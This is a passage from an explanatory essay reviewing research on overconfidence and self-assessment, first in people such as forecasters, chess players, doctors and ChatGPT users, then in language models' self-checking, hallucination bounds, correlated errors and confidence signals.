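| The same people on the other group's field | 90% | 41% |
| Currency experts and well-informed novices, predicting exchange rates | 90% | 40% to 56% |
| Advertising, petroleum and money management professionals, among others | 90% or 95% | 40% to 60% |
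| Finance chiefs, predicting stock market returns | 80% | 36% |
| Auditors, estimating account balances | 98% | 93% |
| Weather forecasters, predicting temperatures | 75% | about 75% |

The auditors had received detailed training in stating probabilities and could revise their answers, so we can't attribute their good results to auditing experience alone. Expertise can even make self-assessment worse. In one study that McKenzie and colleagues cite, graduate students in finance were more overconfident about changes in share prices than undergraduates.

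Asking for ranges probably makes people look more overconfident than other kinds of question do. An essay co-written by Matthew Mandelkern argues that people asked for a range try to be informative as well as accurate. McKenzie and colleagues give the example of a house that sells for $525,000. Many buyers would find an estimate of $480,000 to $520,000 more useful than one of $200,000 to $800,000, even though only the second contains the price. Still, somebody who acts on 90% ranges needs them to contain the true value about 90% of the time. One American manufacturer planned a factory around its marketing staff's range for future sales, and the factory could not meet the demand.

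People who consult experts don't expect this problem. McKenzie and colleagues asked another 136 students to predict the results for the percentage questions. The students correctly predicted that experts' ranges would be narrower and better centred, and they were close on how often novices' ranges would contain the truth, guessing 48%. But they thought experts' ranges would contain it 75% of the time, and the actual figure was 44%. An expert is still worth consulting for a best guess, but her claim to be 90% sure may deserve no more trust than a novice's.

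### Claiming to know things that don't exist

Knowing a subject also gives people a general belief that they know it, and they may rely on this belief when judging what they know about a particular point. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning tested this in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015). They asked people how much they knew about personal finance and then how familiar they were with a list of financial terms. The researchers had made up three of the terms, including "pre-rated stocks" and "annualized credit". People who thought they knew more about finance claimed to know more about the made-up terms, even after the researchers controlled for their scores on a financial knowledge test.

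This correlation could mean that some people exaggerate about everything. Atir and colleagues therefore changed how knowledgeable people felt by giving some of them an easy geography quiz and others a hard one. Those who took the easy quiz thought they knew more about geography and were more likely to claim knowledge of American places that don't exist. Warning people that some terms on a list were invented did not remove the link between feeling expert and claiming to know invented terms.

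The experiments concern people who consider themselves knowledgeable, few of whom can have been professional experts. But the results suggest one way that learning can harm self-assessment. In terms of Moore and Healy's rule, a person who has learned part of a subject raises her prior expectation for all of it, including the parts she never studied.

David Dunning and Carmen Sanchez found a similar problem in beginners. APS Observer's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?* summarises their "beginner's bubble" hypothesis that people with no experience of a task are not overconfident, but become strikingly overconfident after a little practice and remain so until their skill catches up with their confidence. Sanchez thinks that doctors are safest when they are either new enough to ask for help or experienced enough to know the answer.

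A study of trainee surgeons fits the first part of this idea. In *Description of the Dunning-Kruger effect in general surgery residents during laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Porto, Frati and colleagues, 2024), 40 first-year residents each removed a pig's gallbladder by keyhole surgery, a procedure almost none of them had much experience with. Two experienced surgeons then scored the videos from 0 to 10. On average, the residents rated themselves slightly too low, at 5.4 against the surgeons' 6.0.

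The worst ten residents scored 3.8 and rated themselves 5.1, while the best ten scored 8.1 and rated themselves 6.1. The best residents made the larger errors, as the noise-plus-bias account predicts for a group that is pessimistic on average, though Porto and colleagues present the results as evidence of the Dunning–Kruger effect.

### When experience can teach people what to trust

Daniel Kahneman, who had long studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who had studied the skilled intuitions of firefighters, wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) to work out where they disagreed. They agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust if the signs she can observe have a stable relation to what happens next, and if she has had the chance to learn that relation through long practice with quick, clear feedback. They also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether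 her intuition is right, because people can feel sure when neither condition holds.

These conditions fit most of the differences between the professions. The weather follows physical regularities, and a forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance finds out within a day whether it rained. A political expert may wait ten years to learn whether a government has fallen, and by then can usually find a reason why the forecast was nearly right. The finance chiefs get a clear answer, but only a year later, and they are forecasting something that hardly anyone can predict. A doctor may never hear what happened to a patient she sent home.

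*Overconfidence over the lifespan* also concludes that extensive practice with immediate, unambiguous feedback can reduce overestimation, overplacement and overprecision, but that people rarely get such feedback. The experts in McKenzie and colleagues' study certainly had not received it. The technology professionals knew their industry, but estimating percentages about it was not part of their daily work, and nobody had tracked how often their estimates were wrong.

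### Chess players who know their ratings

If regularity and quick feedback were enough, tournament chess players should judge themselves very well. A game has a definite result, and each player has a public rating that rises and falls with her results. Under the usual system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, the difference between two ratings predicts how the players will do against each other:

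expected share of points = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

D is the player's rating minus her opponent's. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. Two players with equal ratings should each expect 50% of the points.

In *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback*, Heck, Benjamin and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,388 rated chess players from 22 countries, who had played in tournaments for an average of 18.8 years. The players reported their current rating and the rating they thought would reflect their true strength. According to Workplace Insight's *Accurate feedback doesn’t necessarily dent people’s overconfidence*, they also predicted their results in imaginary ten-game matches against opponents of various strengths.

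On average, players thought their true strength was 89 rating points above their actual rating. By the rating formula, someone who really was 89 points stronger than her opponent would score about 62% on average. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don’t Dent Positive Self-Assessments* reports that average players did expect to win about six games in ten against someone with the same rating. About 60% of players felt underrated, four times as many as felt overrated. The weakest players overestimated themselves the most, and the top-rated players were calibrated.

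Some of the players who felt underrated were probably right. Ratings depend partly on luck and lag behind players who are improving quickly, and the sample included children as young as five. But if this explained most of the 89 points, many players should have reached the rating they claimed after playing more games. A year later, only 11.3% of the overconfident players had done so. The test is strict, since a player who gained half the points she expected would still fail it, but the result leaves little doubt that most of these players had been too optimistic.

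The dual-burden account, which Dunning repeated to APS Observer when discussing the study, fits this result less well than it seems to. A weak player doesn't need to understand chess to read her rating, or to know that equal ratings predict an equal match. Her lack of skill could still mislead her about why she loses. If she can't see that her opponent outplayed her from the start, she may blame the one blunder she noticed and conclude that she is better than her rating but careless.

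Other studies of games also distinguish between knowing one's level and predicting one's results. Park and Santos-Pinto asked chess and poker players to predict how they would finish in tournaments. Both groups were too optimistic, but the chess players' knowledge of their own strength made their predictions informed guesses, while the poker players' predictions were no better than random. *Unskilled and optimistic* notes that the weaker players in that study were more overconfident than the better ones, and reports new evidence that people can know how they compare with others and still predict results that are too good.

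### What people do with feedback

Optimism survives feedback partly because people remember the feedback selectively. Huffman and colleagues, in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory* (2022), studied managers who repeatedly competed for rewards at work and learned where they had placed each time. Given their past results, 48% of the managers were overconfident in their predictions and only 21% were underconfident. Managers with long experience were about as overconfident as the rest. The managers also remembered their past results as better than they had been, and those who overestimated them most tended to make the most overconfident predictions.

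*A newly detected bias in self-evaluation* describes a subtler cause that would operate even if people remembered everything. In its experiments, people reacted less strongly to feedback when they already rated themselves highly. Suppose someone rates herself 50 out of 100, and praise raises this to 60. Equally strong criticism then lowers it by only 9, to 51. If the criticism comes first, her rating falls to 40, and the praise then raises it by 11, also to 51. In either order, balanced feedback raises her self-rating slightly. The measured bias was only around 1% of the strength of the feedback, so it can't explain much of the chess players' optimism unless it builds up over many games.

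Another explanation is that chess players and forecasters get feedback about different things. A forecaster who repeatedly says "70%" gets a record of how often it rained on those days, which is feedback on her confidence itself. If it rained only half the time, she should say "50%" in future, even if she gets no better at predicting the weather. A chess player learns from her results how strong she is, and she becomes a better player, but nobody asks her how many points she expects to score in a tournament, so she never learns that she expects too many. Kahneman and Klein's conditions, which chess meets, are mainly about whether experts learn to make good judgements. Learning how confident to be apparently requires practice in stating one's confidence and comparing it with the results.

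Even this kind of practice may not improve discrimination, because a forecaster who has only corrected the probabilities she states is no better at telling wet days from dry ones. She needs better evidence, or better use of it, to improve at that.

### Training self-monitoring while skill stays fixed

Kruger and Dunning's logic training changed both what people knew and how they judged themselves. To find out whether self-monitoring can improve separately, researchers must hold task performance steady. Carpenter and colleagues tried this in *Domain-general enhancements of metacognitive ability through adaptive training* (2019). Participants made simple visual judgements over several sessions and rated their confidence in each one, while the program adjusted the difficulty to keep their success rate steady. One group received feedback and rewards based on how well their confidence matched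 their accuracy, and a control group received them based on accuracy alone.

Metacognitive efficiency rose in the group trained on confidence and stayed the same in the control group. The improvement carried over to a memory task that nobody had trained on. If these results are correct, they would be strong evidence that people have a general ability to monitor themselves, which they can improve without learning more about the task.

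Rouy and colleagues questioned the result in *Metacognitive improvement* (2022). Carpenter and colleagues had not paid participants for performance in the first session. People may have rated their confidence carelessly, then more carefully once money depended on it, which would look like an effect of training. The instructions for rating confidence also conflicted with how the experiment rewarded the ratings, so participants could have improved by working out what earned points. When Rouy and colleagues repeated the experiment with rewards throughout and consistent instructions, they found moderate evidence that training had no effect.

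Feedback can also fail to improve self-assessment on professional tasks. In *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, 69 trainee doctors diagnosed 12 cases and rated their confidence, and about half received feedback. They got about 42% of their diagnoses right and were somewhat overconfident overall. Their average confidence was 6.2 when they were right and 5.2 when they were wrong, so they could partly tell their correct diagnoses from their incorrect ones.

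Feedback made no reliable difference to the doctors' overall calibration. In a further analysis, doctors who received feedback were less confident when their diagnoses were right, with no reliable change when they were wrong. Learning that she makes many mistakes gives a doctor reason to be less sure in general, but it doesn't help her find the mistakes. To do that, she also needs to learn what distinguishes the cases she gets wrong, which is medical knowledge.

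### Higher scores with ChatGPT's help

AI systems can raise people's scores without teaching them anything, so researchers can test whether self-assessment improves along with the score. *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) gave participants the 20 logic questions that Jansen and colleagues had used and required them to consult ChatGPT at least once per question.

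In the first study, 246 people scored 13.0 on average but thought they had scored 16.5. Jansen and colleagues' participants, working without AI, had overestimated their scores by only 1.4 points. ChatGPT therefore seemed to have made self-assessment much worse, but the two groups took the test years apart and under different conditions. For a second study, Fernandes and colleagues recruited their own comparison group and offered everyone a bonus for estimating their score accurately.

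| | With ChatGPT (245 people) | Without it (207) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, out of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Average estimated score | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimation | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Confidence when right, from 0 to 100 | 86 | 78 |
| Confidence when wrong | 83 | 73 |
| AUROC | 0.62 | 0.61 |

The people with ChatGPT scored 3.6 points higher and raised their estimates by a similar amount, so they overestimated themselves about as much as the others did. Their confidence was also no better a guide to which of their answers were right. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) cites the experiments as the main evidence that AI use can make self-assessment less accurate. The first study seems to support this, but the second, which has the better comparison, doesn't.

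Fernandes and colleagues also conclude that the Dunning–Kruger effect disappears when people use AI. In their first study, the lowest-scoring group overestimated their scores by 4.5 points and the highest-scoring group by 1.7, and their second study found a reliable difference in the same direction. Dolan (2025), in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, is therefore wrong to take the conclusion to mean that weak and strong performers overestimated themselves by similar amounts.

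When Fernandes and colleagues report that the Dunning–Kruger effect disappeared with AI, they are referring to a parameter in a statistical model. In this model, a person's estimate depends on her skill plus a bias, divided by a noise factor. When the factor is 1, estimates rise as steeply as skill does, and when it is larger, they rise less steeply. Fernandes and colleagues count the effect as present only when the factor is above 1 and the bias is positive. In the two comparisons, the factor was 1.78 and 1.53 for people without AI, and 1.01 and 1.13 for people with it. This is some evidence that estimates followed skill more closely with ChatGPT, but the scores of people who used it were bunched together, which makes the slope harder to estimate.

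The scores were close together because many people mostly submitted ChatGPT's answers. In the first study, 59% said they relied on it heavily, often by pasting in the question and accepting the reply. ChatGPT averaged 13.65 on its own, slightly more than the people using it.

Participants in the first study also estimated what ChatGPT would score by itself, and their average guess after the test was 17.7. Anyone who submitted ChatGPT's answers with that estimate in mind would expect a high score, so participants' overestimation may have had less to do with their view of their own reasoning than with their view of ChatGPT's. People who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more in both studies (the correlations were about 0.2), which suggests that people can know how such systems work without knowing how often the systems are right.

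The way AI systems present their answers may add to the problem. Koch describes an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues in which longer explanations from a language model made people more confident in its answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In another experiment, by Li and colleagues, people's confidence in their own judgements moved towards the confidence an AI system expressed, and the change lasted after they stopped using the system.

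These participants used a version of ChatGPT from May 2024. If a newer system answered 17 of the 20 questions correctly, people who pasted in the questions and guessed that they had scored 17 would appear perfectly calibrated without being any better at judging an argument. They would still have trouble finding the three wrong answers, because checking ChatGPT's reasoning on a logic question takes some skill in logic, which ChatGPT's help had not given them.

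## When recognising a good answer takes less skill than producing one

Many answers are easier to check than to find. Someone who can't solve a difficult sudoku can still check a completed grid by making sure every row, column and box contains each digit once. Whether poor performers can see their mistakes therefore depends on the task as well as their skill.

Kruger and Dunning's argument fits grammar because people use the same rule to write a sentence and to check it. A sudoku, however, is hard to solve but mechanical to check. As grids get larger, the time needed to check a solution grows modestly, while the time known methods take to find one can grow exponentially. Formal proofs are similar. Finding one may take years, but checking it requires no mathematical insight, because mathematicians write formal proofs in a language precise enough for a program called a proof checker to confirm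 that each step follows from the earlier ones.

Open-ended advice is hard to check. Suppose someone asks whether to leave a steady job and start a business. No rule settles the question, the result takes years to become clear, and nobody finds out how the other choice would have gone. A friend can look for flaws in the advice, but to do this well she needs to know about business, just as the adviser does.

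People sometimes recognise quality they couldn't produce. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, give the example of readers who can see the brilliance of Shakespeare's prose without being able to reproduce it. But they add that such quality is difficult to measure objectively, which makes it hard to test whether a confident reader is right.

Facts are a less obvious case, because producing and checking an answer draw on the same knowledge. But recognising a fact may take less of that knowledge than recalling it. Someone who can't name the capital of Australia may still recognise Canberra as the answer when she hears it.

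### A lower bound on generated errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that, under certain conditions, a language model that is bad at telling valid statements from errors must also generate many errors. The result applies to a model after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to imitate a large body of text.

Suppose there are V valid statements and E plausible errors on some subject. Kalai and colleagues imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are errors picked at random. They turn the model into a judge with a simple rule. A statement counts as valid if the model would generate it with a probability above 1/E, and otherwise it counts as an error. Then:

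rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × (rate of misjudged statements) − V/E − δ

Here δ (delta) measures miscalibration, the difference between how often the model generates statements above the cut-off and how often such statements occur in the training text.

The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real training text does contain errors, so Kalai and colleagues expect real models to make even more mistakes. The bound is also weak unless the two subtracted terms are small. V/E is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is usually small after pretraining, because if it were large, rescaling the model's probabilities would make the model better at imitating the text.

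The proof considers the judge's two possible mistakes separately. One is accepting an error. Each error makes up 1/(2E) of the test, but the judge accepts an error only if the model generates it with a probability above 1/E. The model therefore generates each accepted error more than twice as often as it appears in the test.

The judge can also reject valid statements. Suppose it rejects a fifth of those in the training text, and so misjudges a tenth of the statements in the test. If the model is calibrated, about a fifth of what it generates must also fall below the cut-off. Nearly all of this fifth must be errors, because there are only V valid statements and the model generates each one below the cut-off with a probability of at most 1/E. The rate of generated errors is therefore again about double the rate of misjudged statements.

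Suppose a model has learned the birthdays of 80 people out of 100. For the other 20, it gives every day a probability of 1/365. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the cut-off is 1/364. The judge rejects the true birthdays of those 20 people, which make up 10% of the test, and gets everything else right. The bound is 2 × 10% − 0.3%, or 19.7%. The model's actual error rate is 19.9%, because its guesses for those 20 people are nearly always wrong.

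A model can avoid these errors by giving up calibration, for instance by always answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues also prove a version for multiple-choice questions that doesn't depend on calibration. With C options and one right answer, the rate of generated errors is at least 2 × (1 − 1/C) times the rate of misjudged statements for at least one cut-off.

The theorem shows that poor judging leads to poor producing, so a model that rarely generates errors must be good at judging. The theorem does not support the converse, which is Kruger and Dunning's claim that people who produce poor work will also judge it poorly.

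A model can meet all the conditions, generate many errors and still be an excellent judge. Suppose that for every person, a model gives the true birthday a probability of 30% and one particular wrong date 70%. It generates errors 70% of the time. As a judge, however, it accepts every true birthday and rejects a random wrong date 363 times out of 364, so it misjudges only 0.14% of the test. It fails only on the wrong date to which it gives 70%, and a random test will rarely include that date. But when the model checks its own answers, it will usually have to judge that date.

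*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry in training. Models trained only to solve problems did not become correspondingly better at judging their own solutions, but models trained only to judge their solutions solved problems about as well as the first group, and sometimes better. This may be because judging a solution often involves working through the problem again, so a model that practises judging also practises solving.

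### Early experiments on self-correction

Researchers have also tested self-checking by asking models to review their own answers. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) gives a reason to doubt this approach, since a model that understood the flaws in its answer could perhaps have avoided them. Even so, a model's criticisms helped people in the study, who found deliberately planted flaws in summaries 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the criticisms.

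*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) reports that models can be worse at recognising good answers than their writing suggests. In 10 of 13 language tests, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 beat people at writing an answer but did worse than them at choosing the right one from a list. On one test of summaries, GPT-4 always chose correctly when the wrong options were obviously wrong, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. The comparison slightly favours writing, because a text has many acceptable summaries and the list had only one right option.

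Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer and answer again. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on school maths problems and multiple-choice common-sense questions. For the last column, the researchers used the correct answers to stop the process as soon as the model got a question right.

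| | First answer | After two rounds of self-review | Stopped when right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, maths | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-3.5, maths | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |

Reviewing their answers without access to the correct ones made the models less accurate. On the maths problems, GPT-3.5 usually kept its first answer, but when it changed one, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. The researchers tested GPT-4 on only 200 questions of each kind, so its two-point drop on common-sense questions could be due to chance. But accuracy also fell for two other models and with several wordings of the request to review.

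The gains in the last column are little evidence that models can correct themselves. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) point out in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* that anyone can solve a multiple-choice question by guessing if somebody rejects each wrong guess. Huang and colleagues found that some earlier studies reporting self-correction had used the correct answers to reject wrong ones in this way.

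Stechly and colleagues gave GPT-4 problems whose solutions are easy to check. One was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Another was colouring a network so that no two connected points share a colour. Although the solutions were easy to check, GPT-4 performed worse on nearly all the tasks when it reviewed its own work, largely because it often rejected valid solutions.

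### Self-checking on different tasks

These experiments used models from 2023, and later work shows in more detail when checking helps. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had models produce many answers to each question and rate them, then kept only the highly rated ones. The gain is the accuracy of the kept answers minus the accuracy of all the model's answers. The table shows results for three sizes of the Qwen-2 model on trivia questions and four-by-four sudokus. Size is the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training.

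| Parameters | Trivia: accuracy | Trivia: gain | Sudoku: accuracy | Sudoku: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 points | 0.6% | 0.0 points |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 points | 2.1% | −0.1 points |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 points | 8.8% | 17.0 points |

Self-checking barely helped on trivia at any model size. The models could check their answers only against the same stored facts they had used to produce them, as a writer can check her grammar only against the grammar she knows. On sudoku, self-checking raised the largest model's accuracy from about 9% to 26%.

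The smaller models gained nothing on sudoku, even though the researchers told them how to check a grid. Checking a grid may take much less skill than solving the puzzle, but it still takes some, because the checker has to apply each rule without error. A weak model can lack the skill to check a grid as well as the skill to solve it.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models on nine kinds of task. They found that checking improved results more on sudoku, logic puzzles and maths problems than on questions about science, social science and common sense. Like Song and colleagues, they explain the difference by saying that checking an answer to a factual question takes essentially the same knowledge as answering it.

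Lu and colleagues also show why a checker's accuracy is a poor measure of its usefulness. If a model gets 90% of questions right, a checker that approves everything is 90% accurate and completely useless. They therefore use a measure of gain like Song and colleagues':

gain = share of approved answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

Suppose a model gets 60 out of 100 questions right, and a checker approves 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. The checker approves 54 right answers and 16 wrong ones, so 77% of the approved answers are right, 17 points more than without the checker. A user could get close to this improvement by asking the model again each time the checker rejected an answer.

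How much a model gains from taking a second look at its answer depends on the model as well as the type of task. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares this second look with a simpler signal, the average probability the model gave to the answer's words. On a set of hard school science questions, the second look was much better at identifying one Qwen model's right answers, but it was little help or even harmful for a DeepSeek model of similar size. It was also harmful for the DeepSeek model on a test designed around popular misconceptions. The second look's advantage over probabilities also shrank when the researchers combined the word probabilities in a better way.

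### Recognising a fact and rejecting one's own mistake

Experiments by Davidson and colleagues seem to contradict the results on trivia. The researchers invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease, and trained eight models on sentences that stated them. The models generally learned to confirm a fact and reject a false version of it before they could produce the fact themselves. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while the ability to check them declined more slowly.

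They found a similar difference in GPT-5.4, a much larger model. When asked for the scores of professional basketball games from around 2013, it was right 50% of the time. When the researchers proposed a score, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones. These figures aren't directly comparable, because random guessing would get half of the yes-or-no questions right but almost never produce a correct score. But recognition was clearly useful. If two people disagreed about a score and one was right, GPT-5.4 would accept only the right answer about 70% of the time and only the wrong one about 2% of the time.

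The two findings are compatible because Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers in their experiments, while the model in Song and colleagues' experiments produced its own. A model may easily reject a wrong score that someone else suggests but still accept the wrong score it would have given, as in the example of the two birthdays. So weaker knowledge can be enough to recognise a correct answer but not to recognise one's own mistake.

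This matters for the dual-burden account too. A student who has forgotten a rule may recognise the right sentence when a friend writes it. But when she checks her own essay, she sees only the wrong sentence, which already looks reasonable to her.

### Errors that the producer and the checker share

A checker can miss many more errors when it shares the misconceptions that caused them. Suppose a model gets 20 out of 100 answers wrong. A checker that misses a tenth of these errors, whatever their cause, will let two through. But if half of the errors come from misconceptions that the checker shares, it will approve all ten of those and miss one of the other ten, so 11 will get through. A second check will not remove the ten if the same misconceptions affect it too.

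Fleming and Daw's simulated observers had the same problem. They detected fewer errors when the evidence they used to judge an action closely matched the evidence they used to choose it. Lu and colleagues found the same problem in language models, which gained least from checking their own answers, slightly more from checking those of related models, and most from checking those of unrelated ones. A model was more likely to approve a wrong solution the more closely it resembled what that model would have written.

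Models that were better at solving problems checked answers more accurately overall, but they gained no more than weaker models did from checking their own work, and they were more likely to approve their own wrong answers. Training models to reason at length made them much better at solving problems and at checking unrelated models' answers, but it reduced how much they gained from checking their own.

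One reason may be that these models already check their work as they go. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of the answers from the Qwen3 models and 73% of those from the DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% for two older model families. Such phrases don't prove that any real checking took place. But if the models did check their work, the remaining errors would be ones their checks tend to miss, so another check of the same kind should add little.

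Using a different model as the checker therefore makes sense, but different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models and found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. The rate was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company. More accurate models also tended to agree more on their errors, so a useful second opinion may become harder to find as models improve.

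*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate. When models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models had the right answer for 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and their errors were independent, most of them would be right on about 98% of questions.

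Voting can correct errors that a model makes on only some attempts, but not errors it makes nearly every time. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same maths questions nine times and took the most common answer to each, which raised its accuracy from 76.7% to 88.2%. A debate between copies of the model, also using nine answers, reached only 83.0%.

### Checks from outside

An outside check can catch even these mistakes, because its result doesn't depend on what the producer finds plausible. A programmer who misunderstands how a sorting function works may read her code several times and see nothing wrong, but when she runs it on a list, she can see that the numbers are in the wrong order. Similarly, a proof checker rejects a step that doesn't follow, even if it looks convincing to the person or model that wrote it.

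Stechly and colleagues tested this by replacing GPT-4's reviews with conventional programs that always checked solutions correctly, and performance improved substantially. Detailed feedback often helped little more than telling GPT-4 that it was wrong. Most of the improvement remained even when the researchers gave no feedback and repeated the original question until the program accepted an answer. GPT-4 didn't need to diagnose its mistakes, because it sometimes produced a correct solution and the program reliably rejected the incorrect ones.

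Outside checks still require someone to decide what to check. They reduce the importance of being able to find an answer but make it more important to specify exactly what would count as a correct one. A program can pass every test and still fail on a case that nobody thought to include. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the theorem as written, which may not be the theorem the mathematician had in mind. If a model misreads a request and then writes both the program and its tests, the tests may contain the same misreading.

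### Counting past successes

People can also estimate their chance of success from how often they have succeeded before, without examining their work. A man who has assembled ten pieces of furniture and had to take eight apart again has good reason to expect trouble with the next one, even if he can't see what he does wrong. Making this estimate takes no skill at the task, so it avoids the dual burden. Anyone can estimate another person's or a language model's chance of success in the same way.

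A track record has to be long enough to give a useful estimate of the success rate. After 80 successes in 100 similar attempts, the true rate is probably between 71% and 87%. After 8 successes in 10, it could be from 44% to 97%. The next task must also resemble the earlier ones, and it may take some knowledge of the subject to tell whether it does.

A track record can make someone well calibrated without helping her find her mistakes. This was true of Anna, who gave every answer 60% confidence. She can do better by keeping separate records for different kinds of question. If she has been right on 90% of geography questions and 30% of history questions, she has good reason to doubt her history answers, even though she can't tell which are wrong.

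People also have to use the record of past attempts, and they may not, as with the chess players who thought they were better than their ratings. Someone also has to decide which attempts succeeded. This is easy for chess games and furniture. For grammar, it takes someone who knows the rules, but that need not be the person whose skill is in question. For advice about jobs and businesses, it is often impossible, because the adviser rarely learns what would have happened if the client had ignored the advice.

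## Where a language model's confidence comes from and how training changes it

A language model's track record shows how often it succeeds, but a user may want to know whether a particular answer is right. Researchers have tried to predict this from signals such as the probabilities a model computes while answering and the confidence it states afterwards. Much of this work builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), a study at the AI company Anthropic of models with up to 52 billion parameters.

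### Word probabilities and repeated answers

The simplest signal of a model's confidence is the probability it gave to the words of its answer, which it computes anyway. For a multiple-choice question, a researcher can read off the probability of each option's letter. Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest models' probabilities were well calibrated on a wide range of questions. But when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", the models chose it too rarely, and calibration got much worse. The models seemed better at comparing options than at judging whether any of them was right.

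Confidence is harder to measure for free-form answers, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. A model that always names the right president may divide its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", so the probability of either wording understates the model's confidence in the answer.

When a model reasons at length before answering, it has usually settled on an answer by the time it writes the final one, so the answer's words get a high probability whether or not the reasoning was sound. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to reason about questions that require facts from several paragraphs. It got 63% of them right, but the published figures imply that the words of its answers had an average probability of nearly 100%.

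Another signal is agreement among repeated answers. A researcher asks the same question many times, with some randomness in how the model picks its words, and counts how often each answer appears. If 27 out of 30 answers are "Canberra", the agreement is 90%. For longer answers, she first has to group the ones that mean the same thing. Generating repeated answers takes many times more computation than generating one, and the level of agreement depends on how much randomness she allows.

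Like a majority vote, agreement between a model's answers is misleading when the model makes the same mistake nearly every time. Agreement can also understate how often a model is right. Kadavath and colleagues mention an example from the AI researcher Owain Evans, in which a model is asked for a composite number (one with smaller factors other than 1) between 1 and 100. There are 74 of them, so a model that picked numbers at random would be right about three quarters of the time, but its answers would rarely agree.

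### Asking the model about its answer

A researcher can also show a model a question with the model's own answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and measure the probability it assigns to "true". Kadavath and colleagues call this probability P(True). They tested it on trivia, arithmetic, school maths, programming and predicting the last word of a passage. When their largest model gave an answer a P(True) above 50%, that answer was far more likely to be right than the model's answers in general.

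The models were worse at judging their own answers than those of smaller models. Without worked examples, P(True) was usually close to 50%. The examples improved calibration more than discrimination. Showing the model several of its other attempts at the same question also helped, especially when the answers were short.

Later results vary widely between models. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) measured P(True) on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering academic and professional subjects. P(True) had an AUROC of 0.86 for Qwen3-32B and 0.64 for Phi-3-mini, but only 0.58 for Llama3-70B, the largest of the three.

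These signals all require an answer. To get a model's confidence before it answers, Kadavath and colleagues had their models answer each trivia question 30 times, then trained them to predict from the question alone what share of their answers would be right. They call this prediction P(IK), for "I know". The table shows the AUROC of P(IK) for two versions of the largest model, one trained on trivia alone and the other on trivia and three other tasks. Neither version was trained on the school maths problems.

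| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Programming | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School maths problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Training on trivia gave the models some ability to predict their success on other tasks, but those predictions were badly calibrated and mostly too low. P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, also rose when the researchers supplied a document containing the answer, although they had trained the models only on questions alone.

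### Readings from activations and stated confidence

Researchers can also record a model's activations on many questions and train a small program, called a probe, to predict from them whether the model's answer will be right. A probe can pick up information that never appears in the answer, but the model may not use that information. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found places where a probe could read a model's confidence but changing the activations didn't affect the model's stated confidence.

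Probes may also reveal less about the model than they seem to. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Seo and colleagues, who traced much of probes' accuracy to superficial patterns in the questions. It also cites Chi and colleagues, who found that when a model answers wrongly because it recalled false information, its activations look the same as when it is right. This resembles a person being confident in a misconception.

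Stated confidence is the easiest signal to get, and researchers can use it even when a company keeps a model's probabilities and activations private. However, models use confidence scales crudely. Liu and colleagues describe a study by Dai in which models rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and over three quarters of the ratings were one of three values. A scale from 0 to 20 gave more informative ratings.

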